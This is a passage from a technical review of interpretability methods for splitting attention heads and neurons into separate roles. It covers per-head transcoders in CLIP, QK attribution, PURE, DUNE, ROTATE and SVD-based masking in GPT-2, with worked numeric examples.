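Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, took the opposite approach and confined features to single heads on purpose. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the picture. To find the heads responsible, they trained a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head:

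$$z=\sigma\bigl([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h]+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the output of head *k*, and σ keeps only the largest activations. Each feature's activation depends on only one head, but the shared decoder lets the feature write in any direction.

This constraint made the reconstruction worse. In a version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, the separate encoders left 8.8 to 12.0 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. An ordinary transcoder of the same size, trained on all the heads together, left 6.8 to 9.4 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with the factor of two to four in language models, because Liu and colleagues held the number of active features fixed and measured the error, while Jermyn and colleagues held the error fixed and measured the number of active features. But in both cases, forcing each feature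 into one head worsened the tradeoff between error and the number of active features.

The constraint also makes it easier to match features to heads. In the ordinary transcoder, the head that contributed most to a typical feature accounted for only 10 to 14 percent of that feature's weight, close to the 6 to 8 percent expected by chance, so assigning these features to heads would be nearly arbitrary. With separate encoders, Liu and colleagues could identify heads whose features responded to images that had little in common except written text. On photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, stopping these heads from passing on information about the image raised average accuracy from 45.6 to 82.4 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point.

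That result shows that the chosen heads matter for reading text in images, but the intervention acted on whole heads, not on the features within them. The result is also not evidence that roles in CLIP stay within one head, because the method confines each feature to a single head. A role that three heads perform together would appear as three or more features. Confining features to heads makes sense for deciding which head to edit, but finding out whether a role extends beyond one head requires a dictionary whose features can span several heads.

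### Explaining where a head attends

None of the dictionaries trained on outputs explains why a head attends to one token rather than another. The SAE on head outputs and the multi-token transcoder both take the attention patterns from the original model. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, though, nearly all the interesting computation is in choosing which option to attend to.

QK attribution uses the sum over pairs of query and key features with which Kamath and colleagues describe an attention score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes it out in full, where an SAE gives the query token's features activations $z_i$ and the key token's features activations $z'_j$:

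$$s=\sum_{i,j}z_i\,z'_j\,\frac{(W_Qd_i)\cdot(W_Kd_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}+\text{bias terms}$$

The fraction depends only on the weights and measures how strongly the head matches feature *i* in a query with feature *j* in a key. The activations determine how much that match contributes on a given text.

This example uses the text about "Aunt Mary Sue" from Kamath and colleagues' study, with invented numbers. The query token "Mary" and the key token "Sue" each have two active features. Each cell gives the contribution of one pair, a query feature and a key feature, to the attention score.

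| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The total is 8.4, and almost all of it comes from two matches. If a head has several roles, we would expect different pairs to dominate in different contexts.

A bias term that combines a query feature with the constant part of the key is the same for every key, at least in a head that ignores position, so it cancels out in the softmax and has no effect on attention. A bias term that combines a key feature with the constant part of the query does affect attention, because it makes the head favour some tokens whatever the query is.

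In practice the sum has far more terms. If 100 features are active at each token, one score is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs. The SAE's reconstruction error also contributes to the score, and a list of features can't explain that part. The result also applies only to one query and one key in one text, as the line width head's unexpected cut-off at 1986 showed.

Researchers can also split the attention score into other parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits it into pairs of weight subcomponents, which come from the network's own matrices and need no SAE. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues looked for low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys align when the head attends strongly. They found them for categories of meaning and for features that bind items in a text together.

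Jermyn and colleagues tried to simplify the problem by learning features specifically for attention. In QK diagonalization, one encoder reads a head's query vectors and another reads its key vectors, and the *i*-th query feature interacts only with the *i*-th key feature:

$$s_{ts}\approx\sum_i u_i(q_t)\,v_i(k_s)$$

With a thousand features on each side, there are a thousand possible interactions to examine instead of a million. Training adjusts the encoders until the softmax of these scores matches the head's real attention pattern.

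A useful solution must have far fewer active terms than the head has dimensions, because the original score is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, one for each coordinate. Jermyn and colleagues could not find a version with simple features that was both sparse enough and reasonably accurate. Almost every attempt relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, and adding more features did not reduce the error. Some of the induction features matched surnames, others syllables starting with C or K, and others words for directions.

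One likely explanation is that the matches a head makes are often too complex for a feature with one query direction and one key direction. Lorsa became less accurate with smaller QK circuits, which supports this. An induction head, for example, has to match any token with a later copy of itself, which takes many directions at once. The researchers then switched to features with several dimensions. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still described the attention layer as lacking an equivalent of the transcoder for MLP blocks.

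### Why counting features does not count roles

Most of these methods give each feature a single output direction. This is enough for a head that always promotes the same word. But an induction head has to write in a different direction when it copies "board" than when it copies "you", so many features are needed to represent its single copying rule.

Sparsity increases the number of features further. In principle, 64 features could span everything a 64-dimensional head writes, but copying any one word might then require dozens of them at once. A dictionary with a separate feature for each common word needs only one at a time, so training favours it if the dictionary is large enough. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features, each predicting a particular token by induction. One is active on "black" when "blackboard" has appeared earlier in the text, and it promotes "board". Lorsa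 also has separate induction units for surnames, abbreviations and Italian.

Feature splitting, the breaking of one behaviour into many narrower features, also affects dictionaries for neurons. Besides the main Arabic script feature, Bricken and colleagues found one that fired on the Arabic prefix "al-", where the main feature did not fire, and another that fired on the first part of characters that the tokenizer splits in two. Suppose two features at right angles to each other often occur together, each with an activation of 1. They add 2 to the sparsity term. A single feature for the combination would have an activation of √2 and add only about 1.4. A larger dictionary has room for more such combinations, whether or not the model treats them as separate.

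One way to try to recover roles is to group features that move information in the same way. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their multi-token features by head loadings and expected two kinds of groups, small ones for specific word patterns and large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law, however many groups they set the algorithm to find. With no gap between small and large groups, the number of groups depends on where one chooses to stop merging them. An SAE trained on two layers gave the same result.

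Features that share an attention pattern may have unrelated jobs. He et al. report that units with the same QK circuit often do related things, but that some groups have no clear connection. Grouping features by attention alone would merge distinct roles in these cases.

Luger and colleagues suggest that some roles may need units with several dimensions. Two to six dimensions might be enough for most of these roles, but a few may need nearly as many as the head has. On this view, the line width head would consist of three units and the answer selection head of one large unit. No existing method produces such units reliably, so someone still has to judge whether a single rule covers a set of features.

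Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows how features can divide a single job. Given "36+62=", six Lorsa units carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt, three for each. For the first number, one unit responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Each unit has its own trigger and output and can be removed without changing the other two, but the model needs all three to identify the number.

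## Splitting a neuron without changing the network

Replacing a layer with a sparse autoencoder or transcoder always introduces some error, so a role found in the replacement may not exist in that form in the original. The alternative is to keep a neuron's own weights and divide them into parts that add up exactly to the original. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron computes

$$a=\sum_j W_jq_j+b$$

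where $q_j$ is the activation of unit *j* in the layer before (an upstream unit), $W_j$ is the weight on that unit and *b* is a constant. Suppose a neuron fires for dogs because of one group of upstream units and for violins because of another. A researcher can then assign the weights on one group to a "dog" part and the weights on the other to a "violin" part. This works only if different meanings reach the neuron through different upstream units. Most of the evidence that they do comes from vision models.

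### From virtual neurons to real channels

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) studied neurons near the end of three ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and estimated how much each upstream unit contributed to its activation on each image. They then grouped the images by these contributions using k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of groups, each around a centre. Each centre defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre. One neuron in ResNet-50 split into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for wild boar.

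An earlier method had grouped images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to judge how similar the images in each group were, and found that grouping by contributions separated the images better. Whole-layer activations reflect everything in a picture, so two photographs of vegetation on the horizon may produce quite different activations if one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat, even though neither object affects the neuron.

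However, k-means always returns as many groups as the user requests, so it would also split a neuron with a single role. Virtual neurons are only a way of labelling images. The network contains no such units, so researchers can't remove one to see what changes.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) built the split into the network in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They worked with channels, the convolutional equivalent of neurons, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 matters for recognising both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The average upstream contributions for these two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47, and the researchers took any value below 0.5 as a sign of two roles. They chose this threshold using WordNet, a database of word meanings. Almost all pairs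 of classes below it were unrelated in meaning, so the method should not split a channel that recognises several breeds of dog by the same features.

They then replaced the channel with three copies. They removed the clock copy's connections to units that mainly signal cauliflower, and the cauliflower copy's connections to units that mainly signal clocks. Both copies kept the connections that aren't specific to either class, so those connections count twice. The third copy has only these shared connections, and the network subtracts its output to correct the total.

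Across all channels that met the criterion, each new channel responded to its own class at 114 or 125 percent of the original activation, and to the other class at −9 or −21 percent. The network's output stays the same, but the method needs class labels, handles only two classes at a time and leaves a third channel with no meaning of its own.

### How DUNE divides the weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, introduced a method, DUNE, that needs neither labels nor a third channel. It has five steps:

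1. Find the inputs that activate the neuron most. In a vision transformer, each patch of an image counts as a separate input. For one of their main experiments, the researchers sampled two patches per image from the ImageNet training set and kept the top 400,000, about 16 percent.
2. For each of these inputs, calculate the contribution vector $c=W\odot q$, whose entries are the products $W_jq_j$. Scale it to length one, so that only the pattern of contributions matters and not how strongly the neuron fired.
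3. Cluster these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. It chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves out ambiguous points. Average each cluster into a profile.
4. Create one subunit per cluster and use the profiles to divide each incoming weight among the subunits.
5. Add the subunits' outputs together to recover the original value.

A margin ρ between 0 and 1 determines how the weights are divided. With two clusters, A and B, subunit A receives all of $W_j$ if

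$$\rho\,\lvert r^{A}_j\rvert>\lvert r^{B}_j\rvert$$

where $r^A_j$ and $r^B_j$ are the entries for upstream unit *j* in the two profiles. Subunit B receives all of it if the reverse holds, and otherwise each gets half. With more clusters, several subunits can win a weight jointly and share it. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters.

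Take a neuron with weights (2, 2, 1), two clusters and a margin of 0.5:

| Upstream unit | Original weight | Profile A | Profile B | Comparison | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 > 0.1, so A wins | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 > 0.1, so B wins | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 < 0.4, so they share | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the input (1, 0, 1), subunit A gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and subunit B gives 0.5. Their sum is 3, the same as the original neuron's. DUNE also divides the constant *b*, so the sum is exact for every input.

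Subunit B is still active here because it has half of the shared weight, even though upstream unit 2, which distinguishes its role, is inactive. The more weight the subunits share, the more they resemble scaled-down copies of the original neuron.

In the transformer experiments, Bağcı and colleagues split the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the block. In the base-size DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the block has 3,072 neurons and writes 768 coordinates, so DUNE sorts whole neurons into groups for each coordinate. A neuron with several roles keeps them all. Many residual stream coordinates mix unrelated triggers, which is not surprising because the coordinates have no special meaning in principle.

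### Why an exact sum does not make the roles independent

The sum is exact only before the nonlinearity. On the input (1, −1, 0), subunit A gives 2 and subunit B gives −2. The original neuron adds these to get 0, and ReLU leaves 0 unchanged. Applying ReLU to each subunit first would give 2 and 0, for a total of 2. The network therefore has to add the subunits before applying ReLU, so they can't operate as two separate neurons.

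This input also fails the causal test for separability. Removing B raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2, so the neuron's response to A's trigger depends on whether B is present.

Such negative contributions arise whenever an upstream activation and its weight have opposite signs. They are not rare, since each channel that Hesse and colleagues created was negative on average for the other class. If each of these channels had its own ReLU, the combined signal would be roughly 14 percent too strong for one class and 25 percent too strong for the other. The coupling would be harmless if B's inputs were always close to zero when A's trigger appeared, but a researcher would have to measure that. In DUNE's transformer experiments, the sum is added directly to the residual stream, so the problem first arises in later layers that read it.

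Any way of dividing the weights, even a random one, gives exact reconstruction. Bağcı and colleagues tried a random division on DINOv2 and scored how similar each unit's 100 most activating images were to one another. Random subunits scored 35.7, about the same as the original units' 36.2, while DUNE's subunits scored 64.9. The pattern of upstream contributions therefore carries information about meaning.

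### Comparison with dictionary features

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with seven kinds of sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on DINOv2 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels. All the methods produced about eight units for each original one. The table shows the two strongest autoencoders and uses the same image similarity score to measure coherence.

| Model | Units | Coherence | ImageNet accuracy | Variance reconstructed |
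|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DINOv2 | Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| DINOv2 | Transcoder | 50.4 | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| DINOv2 | DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 36.4 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Archetypal SAE | 59.2 | 84.9% | 79.8% |
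| ViT-B/16 | Transcoder | 46.3 | 85.1% | 93.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | DUNE | 71.1 | 85.1% | 100% |

DUNE's accuracy and reconstruction follow from its construction, so only the coherence scores are evidence of the split's quality. These scores cover only the strongest activations and can be misleading. When the researchers clustered raw activations and used the cluster centres as units, coherence rose to 80.1. But a single concept predicted those units' activity on new images less accurately than it predicted the activity of DUNE's subunits, with average correlations of 0.26 and 0.34 respectively.

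Other methods scored higher than DUNE on some measures. On ViT-B/16, the Archetypal SAE had a slightly higher correlation of this kind (0.45 against 0.43), although its result varied a great deal between runs. The researchers also used three vision-language models to pick the more coherent of two sets of images. DUNE won 79 percent of its comparisons on ViT-B/16, more than any other method. On DINOv2 it won 67 percent, but semi-NMF, an older linear method, won 78 percent. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, splitting barely improved the correlation (from 0.18 to 0.19), while the Matching Pursuit SAE reached 0.33. DUNE's subunits are about as interpretable as good dictionary features in several vision models, and they have no reconstruction error.

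Bağcı and colleagues give no figures for PURE because it creates no units to run these tests on. The nearest comparison is a version of DUNE that, like PURE, uses k-means. Its coherence on DINOv2 was only 52.7, but its correlation was slightly higher, at 0.36.

The number of subunits depends on DUNE's settings, so it isn't a count of roles. With the top 60,000 activations, DUNE split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units and produced about four subunits per unit overall. With the top 400,000, it produced about eight. The researchers adjusted such settings to match the size of the dictionaries they were comparing against.

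### Removing an object from a caption

Because the subunits are part of the network, researchers can switch them off. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, after splitting one layer of its vision encoder. They used 2,955 pairs, each made up of a photograph and an object the model had mentioned in its caption. For each pair, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and used attribution patching to find the subunits that pushed the answer towards "Yes". They then suppressed these subunits and checked whether the new caption still mentioned that object, and whether it still mentioned the others.

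The researchers tried many strengths of intervention. The table compares settings that removed the target object from a little over half of the captions.

| Units suppressed | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE | 54% | 67% |

DUNE did this by setting subunits to zero, while the other two methods had to push activations well below zero. Setting the original units to zero removed the target from at most 19 percent of captions.

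The split clearly makes the intervention more selective, but a third of the other objects still disappeared. The captions also suggest that the model often substitutes the next best description. Without its "pizza" subunits it described a flatbread with the same toppings, and without its "train" subunits it described a tractor on a gravel path. Each intervention suppressed subunits from many different units, so the experiment does not show whether any single unit's roles can be removed one at a time.

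### Neurons in language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, again splitting the coordinates that an MLP block writes. Reconstruction was still exact, but the subunits were harder to interpret. In one layer of Gemma, written descriptions predicted the activity of DUNE's subunits with a score of 75.9, compared with 62.1 for the original units and 80.7 for the best SAE. In another test, a language model had to find the one passage among five that did not activate a unit. It succeeded 20.8 percent of the time for DUNE, hardly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, and 27.8 percent for the same SAE.

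When the researchers counted a unit as active only above 75 percent of its maximum, DUNE's score on this test rose to 38.3 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for the SAE. The subunits' activations therefore often have a clear meaning when they are strong, but mostly not when they are weak. DUNE may also split a single role among several subunits. For example, it split one coordinate into 24 subunits, including one for HTML tags and CSS classes and another for font styles in web design.

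Other researchers have sorted the causes of a unit's activity in language models without splitting any weights. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) extended PURE's idea to transcoder features. They grouped the texts that activate a feature by the earlier features and attention heads that contribute to its activation. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead groups a neuron's activating texts by meaning. For one neuron in a Llama model, this separated parts of web addresses from irregular strings of letters. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that grouping by meaning is not always enough, because it ignores what caused the activation.

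The closest counterpart for the neurons inside an MLP block is ROTATE, a method that Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, applied to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It splits a neuron's weight vector *w* without running any text through the model. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix *U* gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to zero, the scores have high kurtosis, and the direction is more likely to have one meaning. ROTATE searches for a direction *v* that minimises

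$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\operatorname{Kurt}(vU)\bigr)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

The cosine term keeps *v* close to the neuron's own weights. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in all.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested these directions causally by removing them one at a time from the neuron's reading weights. For each neuron, they took the 1,000 inputs that activated it most and matched each input to the direction it aligned with best. Removing an input's own direction brought the activation close to zero, while removing another direction left it almost unchanged. This is a more direct test of separable roles within one neuron than any in the DUNE experiments. Part of the result is automatic, because the researchers had matched each input to the direction that contributed most. ROTATE's split is also only approximate. Together, the directions reproduce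 the angle of the original weights well (cosine similarity above 0.95), but can fall short of their length by up to 30 percent.

ROTATE can also split a neuron's writing direction. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one part and had the model decode the rest into words, tokens associated with that part appeared 87 to 90 percent less often, and tokens associated with other parts appeared slightly more often on average. But these parts are not separate roles, because the neuron always writes them together.

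## Splitting a head along the singular directions of its weights

Unlike a neuron, an attention head reads and writes along many directions, and singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts them into pairs. It rewrites any matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one map that takes the input's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. In an OV matrix, a term reads from the attended token and writes to the residual stream. In a QK matrix, a term adds $\sigma_k(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$ to the unscaled attention score, so it matches one query direction with one key direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms in each matrix.

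The calculation needs only the weights, without text, labels or training, and the terms add up exactly to the original matrix. As with DUNE, an exact sum does not show that the parts are roles. The head's own 64 coordinates also give an exact sum of 64 rank-one maps, even though those coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. SVD gives the same terms whatever the rotation, but strength is the only criterion for choosing them.

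### From lists of tokens to signals between heads

In 2022, researchers applied SVD to the OV matrices and MLP weights of GPT-2 medium and listed the tokens each singular direction promotes. They judged 70 to 80 percent of the 50 strongest directions in the later layers to be interpretable. Deleting a direction changed the model's predictions for related tokens much more than for unrelated ones.

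A list of tokens does not show whether later heads read a direction. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick investigated this in *Talking Heads* (2024), using a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced for how strongly two matrices interact:

$$\text{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

The score is high if one head writes along directions that the other reads. Merullo and colleagues found signals in one- or two-dimensional subspaces through which an earlier head influenced a later head's queries or values. They could control these signals by intervening on them, but they did not find such a subspace for keys.

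Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, found that the signals between heads in GPT-2 small very often involve only a few singular directions. They developed this into a way of explaining single attention decisions in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). Since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, they take the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, and find the smallest set of singular directions that accounts for the result. Some of the signals they found are responsible for attention sinks, according to their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*

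### Learning a mask for each direction

This earlier work was mostly about how heads communicate. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked whether a single head performs several independent computations along different singular directions.

They first had to deal with biases, the constants that GPT-2 adds to its queries, keys and values. If one puts a 1 in front of the stream vector, so that $\tilde x=(1,x)$, the biases become an extra column of the weights:

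$$q_i\cdot k_j=\tilde x_i^{\top}\,[\,b_Q\;\;W_Q\,]^{\top}[\,b_K\;\;W_K\,]\,\tilde x_j$$

The product of the two bracketed matrices is the augmented QK matrix. It still has rank 64, while the augmented OV matrix has rank 65. Ahmad and colleagues did the same for the input and output weights of each MLP block.

They then gave every singular direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value, and trained the masks while leaving the model's weights fixed. The objective was

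$$\mathcal L=\text{KL}\bigl(p\,\Vert\,p_m\bigr)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ differ from the original predictions $p$. The second term pushes masks towards zero, so a direction keeps a high mask only if the predictions depend on it.

In OV matrices and MLP blocks, a masked direction receives a substitute signal from a corrupted prompt. If $x$ is the original activation and $x'$ the corrupted one, the input to direction *k* is $m_kx+(1-m_k)x'$. This keeps the input to later layers realistic. In QK matrices, the masked part is removed without a substitute. A head has only one softmax, so a substitute would add a second set of scores to the first. The corrupted prompt is also similar to the original, so its scores could be nearly the same. Training would then set the mask to zero even for a direction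 the task needs.

Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks in GPT-2 small for three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and Gender Pronoun. In Greater-Than, the model must complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In Gender Pronoun, it completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". Exact match appears to measure how often the masked model makes the same prediction as the original.

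| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, original and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Greater-Than | 95% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not reported |
| Gender Pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Most directions are therefore unnecessary for any one of these tasks. The low match on Greater-Than may be less serious than it looks, because many years are correct and a small change in probabilities can alter which year ranks first. But without an accuracy figure, one can't tell whether the masked model still gives later years higher probability.

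The remaining 9 percent for IOI is also a large number of directions, about 3,200 of the roughly 37,000 in GPT-2 small if the count includes every head and MLP block. Ahmad and colleagues say the learned masks do much better than choosing directions at random or by largest singular value, but they give no figures.

### Three directions in head 9.6

Head 6 in layer 9 (9.6) is one of the heads known to copy names in IOI. Ahmad and colleagues examined which tokens scored highly along each direction of its QK matrix and described three of these directions.

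| Singular direction | Proposed function | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Detects the first token | 0.53 |
| 7th | Separates names from actions | 0.64 |
| 28th | Detects names | 0.97 |

Along the seventh direction, names had an average score of +3.52, and words such as "went" and "gave" had an average of −4.44. The researchers conclude that the head performs several independent computations.

However, the three labels don't show that the head has three roles. The seventh and 28th directions both raise the scores of names, so they could be two parts of one rule, "attend to names". To tell them apart, we would need text where one direction affects the outcome and the other doesn't. The first direction may just reflect the first token's use as an attention sink.

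The description of the 28th direction is also imprecise. In the examples given, first mentions of a name scored between 4.05 and 5.68 on this direction, but the word "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than some second mentions of names, which scored 2.07.

Results from the other tasks show that high scores on the right tokens are weak evidence that a direction has a function. In Greater-Than, the 26th direction of head 9.1 gave its highest score to the relevant year in 90.9 percent of prompts, yet its mask was almost zero. Five directions with masks of 1 also tended to score that year highest, two of them in more than 99 percent of prompts. These five probably serve one role, so counting directions would overstate the number of roles.

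The strongest OV direction in head 11.7 is another example. It promotes "herself" and "her", but it was equally active in sentences about men and women, so it can't help the model choose between "he" and "she". As expected, its mask was also almost zero.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the causal role of each direction, but they ran a causal test on the Gender Pronoun task. They took gender-sensitive OV directions from several heads, replaced the activation of each with its average for the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. This changed 83.5 percent of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7 percent of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the directions' singular values raised these figures to 100 and 67 percent, and multiplying them by five reversed every prediction.

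The directions clearly influence the choice of pronoun, although steering it reliably toward either pronoun required unnaturally strong signals. The experiment changed directions in several heads together, so it does not test whether one can remove a role from a head without affecting the head's other roles.

### How SVD can mix two roles

SVD always returns orthogonal directions, even if the roles in a head are not orthogonal. Suppose role A reads the first coordinate of its input and writes (1, 0), while role B reads the second coordinate and writes (0.6, 0.8). The head's OV matrix is then

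$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

These roles are separable. Deleting the first input coordinate removes A and leaves B exactly as it was. But the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, and the reading directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each singular direction reads an equal mixture of both triggers, so removing either one damages both roles:

| Change to the head | Output for A's trigger | Output for B's trigger |
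|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| First singular direction removed | (0.2, −0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Second singular direction removed | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |

After the second removal, the head can no longer distinguish the two triggers. A researcher who relied on this experiment would conclude that the roles use the same mechanism.

The amount of mixing depends on how much the roles differ in strength. Let *a* and *b* be their strengths, with *a* the larger, and let *c* be the cosine between their writing directions. If their reading directions are orthogonal, the leading singular direction is tilted away from the stronger role's trigger by an angle θ, where

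$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2abc}{a^2-b^2}$$

The weaker role's share of the leading reading direction, measured by squared length, is $\sin^2\theta$.

| Strengths | Cosine between writing directions | Weaker role's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 and 1 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 1.05 and 1 | 0.125 | 32% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.125 | 1% |

A cosine of 0.125 is typical of two unrelated directions in a 64-dimensional space, so chance overlap is enough to cause serious mixing if two roles are almost equally strong. Roles could easily be that close in strength in a head with 64 directions. If the singular values fell in equal ratios and the largest were 20 times the smallest, neighbouring values would differ by only 5 percent.

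Even when one role is much stronger than the other, SVD can get the weaker role's direction wrong. With strengths of 3 and 1, the second singular direction writes along about (−0.05, 1.00), because it must be at right angles to the first, but role B writes along (0.6, 0.8). SVD recovers both roles exactly only if they differ in strength and are orthogonal on both the reading and writing sides. If they are orthogonal but equally strong, any rotation of the two pairs is an equally valid SVD.

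In practice, singular directions can keep roles separate even when their singular values are close. The two strongest OV directions in head 9.7 have singular values of 9.23 and 8.87, only 4 percent apart. In the token lists that Ahmad and colleagues give, one promotes "their" and "they" and the other promotes "his" and "he". These directions look unmixed, and plural and masculine pronouns are plausible candidates for separate roles. In head 10.9, by contrast, the two strongest directions both promote "her" and "she", which looks like one role divided in two.

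When two roles mix across singular directions, those directions together still span both roles. A researcher can group directions with similar singular values, then look within each group for a subspace fitted to each task. Masks on single directions can't do this. Ahmad and colleagues suggest letting the directions change during training. Separating more roles than the matrix's rank requires a method that allows more pieces than SVD does.

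### Whether training makes roles orthogonal

The objection would matter less if training tended to make the directions a head uses orthogonal. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) presents evidence that training can do this, from a small model whose features could be observed directly. The model had to store more features than it had dimensions and recover them accurately. It also had an attention head that learned to attend when particular pairs of features were present, one in the query token and one in the key token.

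In one run, the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features. After training, each pair lined up with its own singular direction. During training, the strongest pair aligned first. The next pair's features then moved away from it until they were at right angles to it, and the process repeated. This separation reduced interference when the model recovered the features.

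The researchers also proved what happens when only one pair matters and the features stay fixed. If $x_1$ is the query feature and $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over all query features, the trained QK matrix has rank one and its query direction is proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$$

The same holds for the key feature. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity and the singular direction matches the feature exactly. Otherwise, the singular direction tilts away from directions where other features are concentrated.

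Features in real models are far from evenly spread. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella estimated this unevenness from sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, then imposed a similar unevenness on fixed features in their small model. The average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. That is substantial alignment, but at a cosine of 0.75, 44 percent of a singular direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the feature.

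These experiments with several pairs also gave the pairs different strengths by design, with target scores of 24, 21, 18 and 15 in the standard setting. The theorem on orthogonality also assumes unequal strengths. The results therefore support SVD in the case where it should work best, but provide little evidence about roles of equal strength.

SVD can also merge roles, most likely the minor ones, when a head responds to more pairs than it has dimensions. When a head with five dimensions had to respond to up to ten pairs, most singular directions still matched one pair each, but the weakest pairs all shared the last direction. The head then couldn't separate these pairs and could match the query feature of one with the key feature of another.

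Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so the researchers tested alignment indirectly. If singular directions align with features, and a head attends because of one or two features, only a few directions should contribute to the attention score. In Pythia-160M, between one and four directions usually accounted for the attention of heads involved in IOI, and this number fell during training. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, so keeping only the directions with the largest singular values could discard directions that a task needs.

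When the researchers rotated the singular directions at random, the concentration disappeared. This rules out a few large singular values as the cause. But the rotation also changes the matrix, so the control does not compare SVD with other exact ways of dividing the same head.

A score can also come mostly from one singular direction when that direction mixes roles. If the matrix in the example above were a QK matrix, role A and role B would each produce a score of 1, and the first singular direction would contribute 0.8 of it in both cases. Evidence that different behaviours of one head rely on different directions would better support separate roles.

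### One head, different incoming signals

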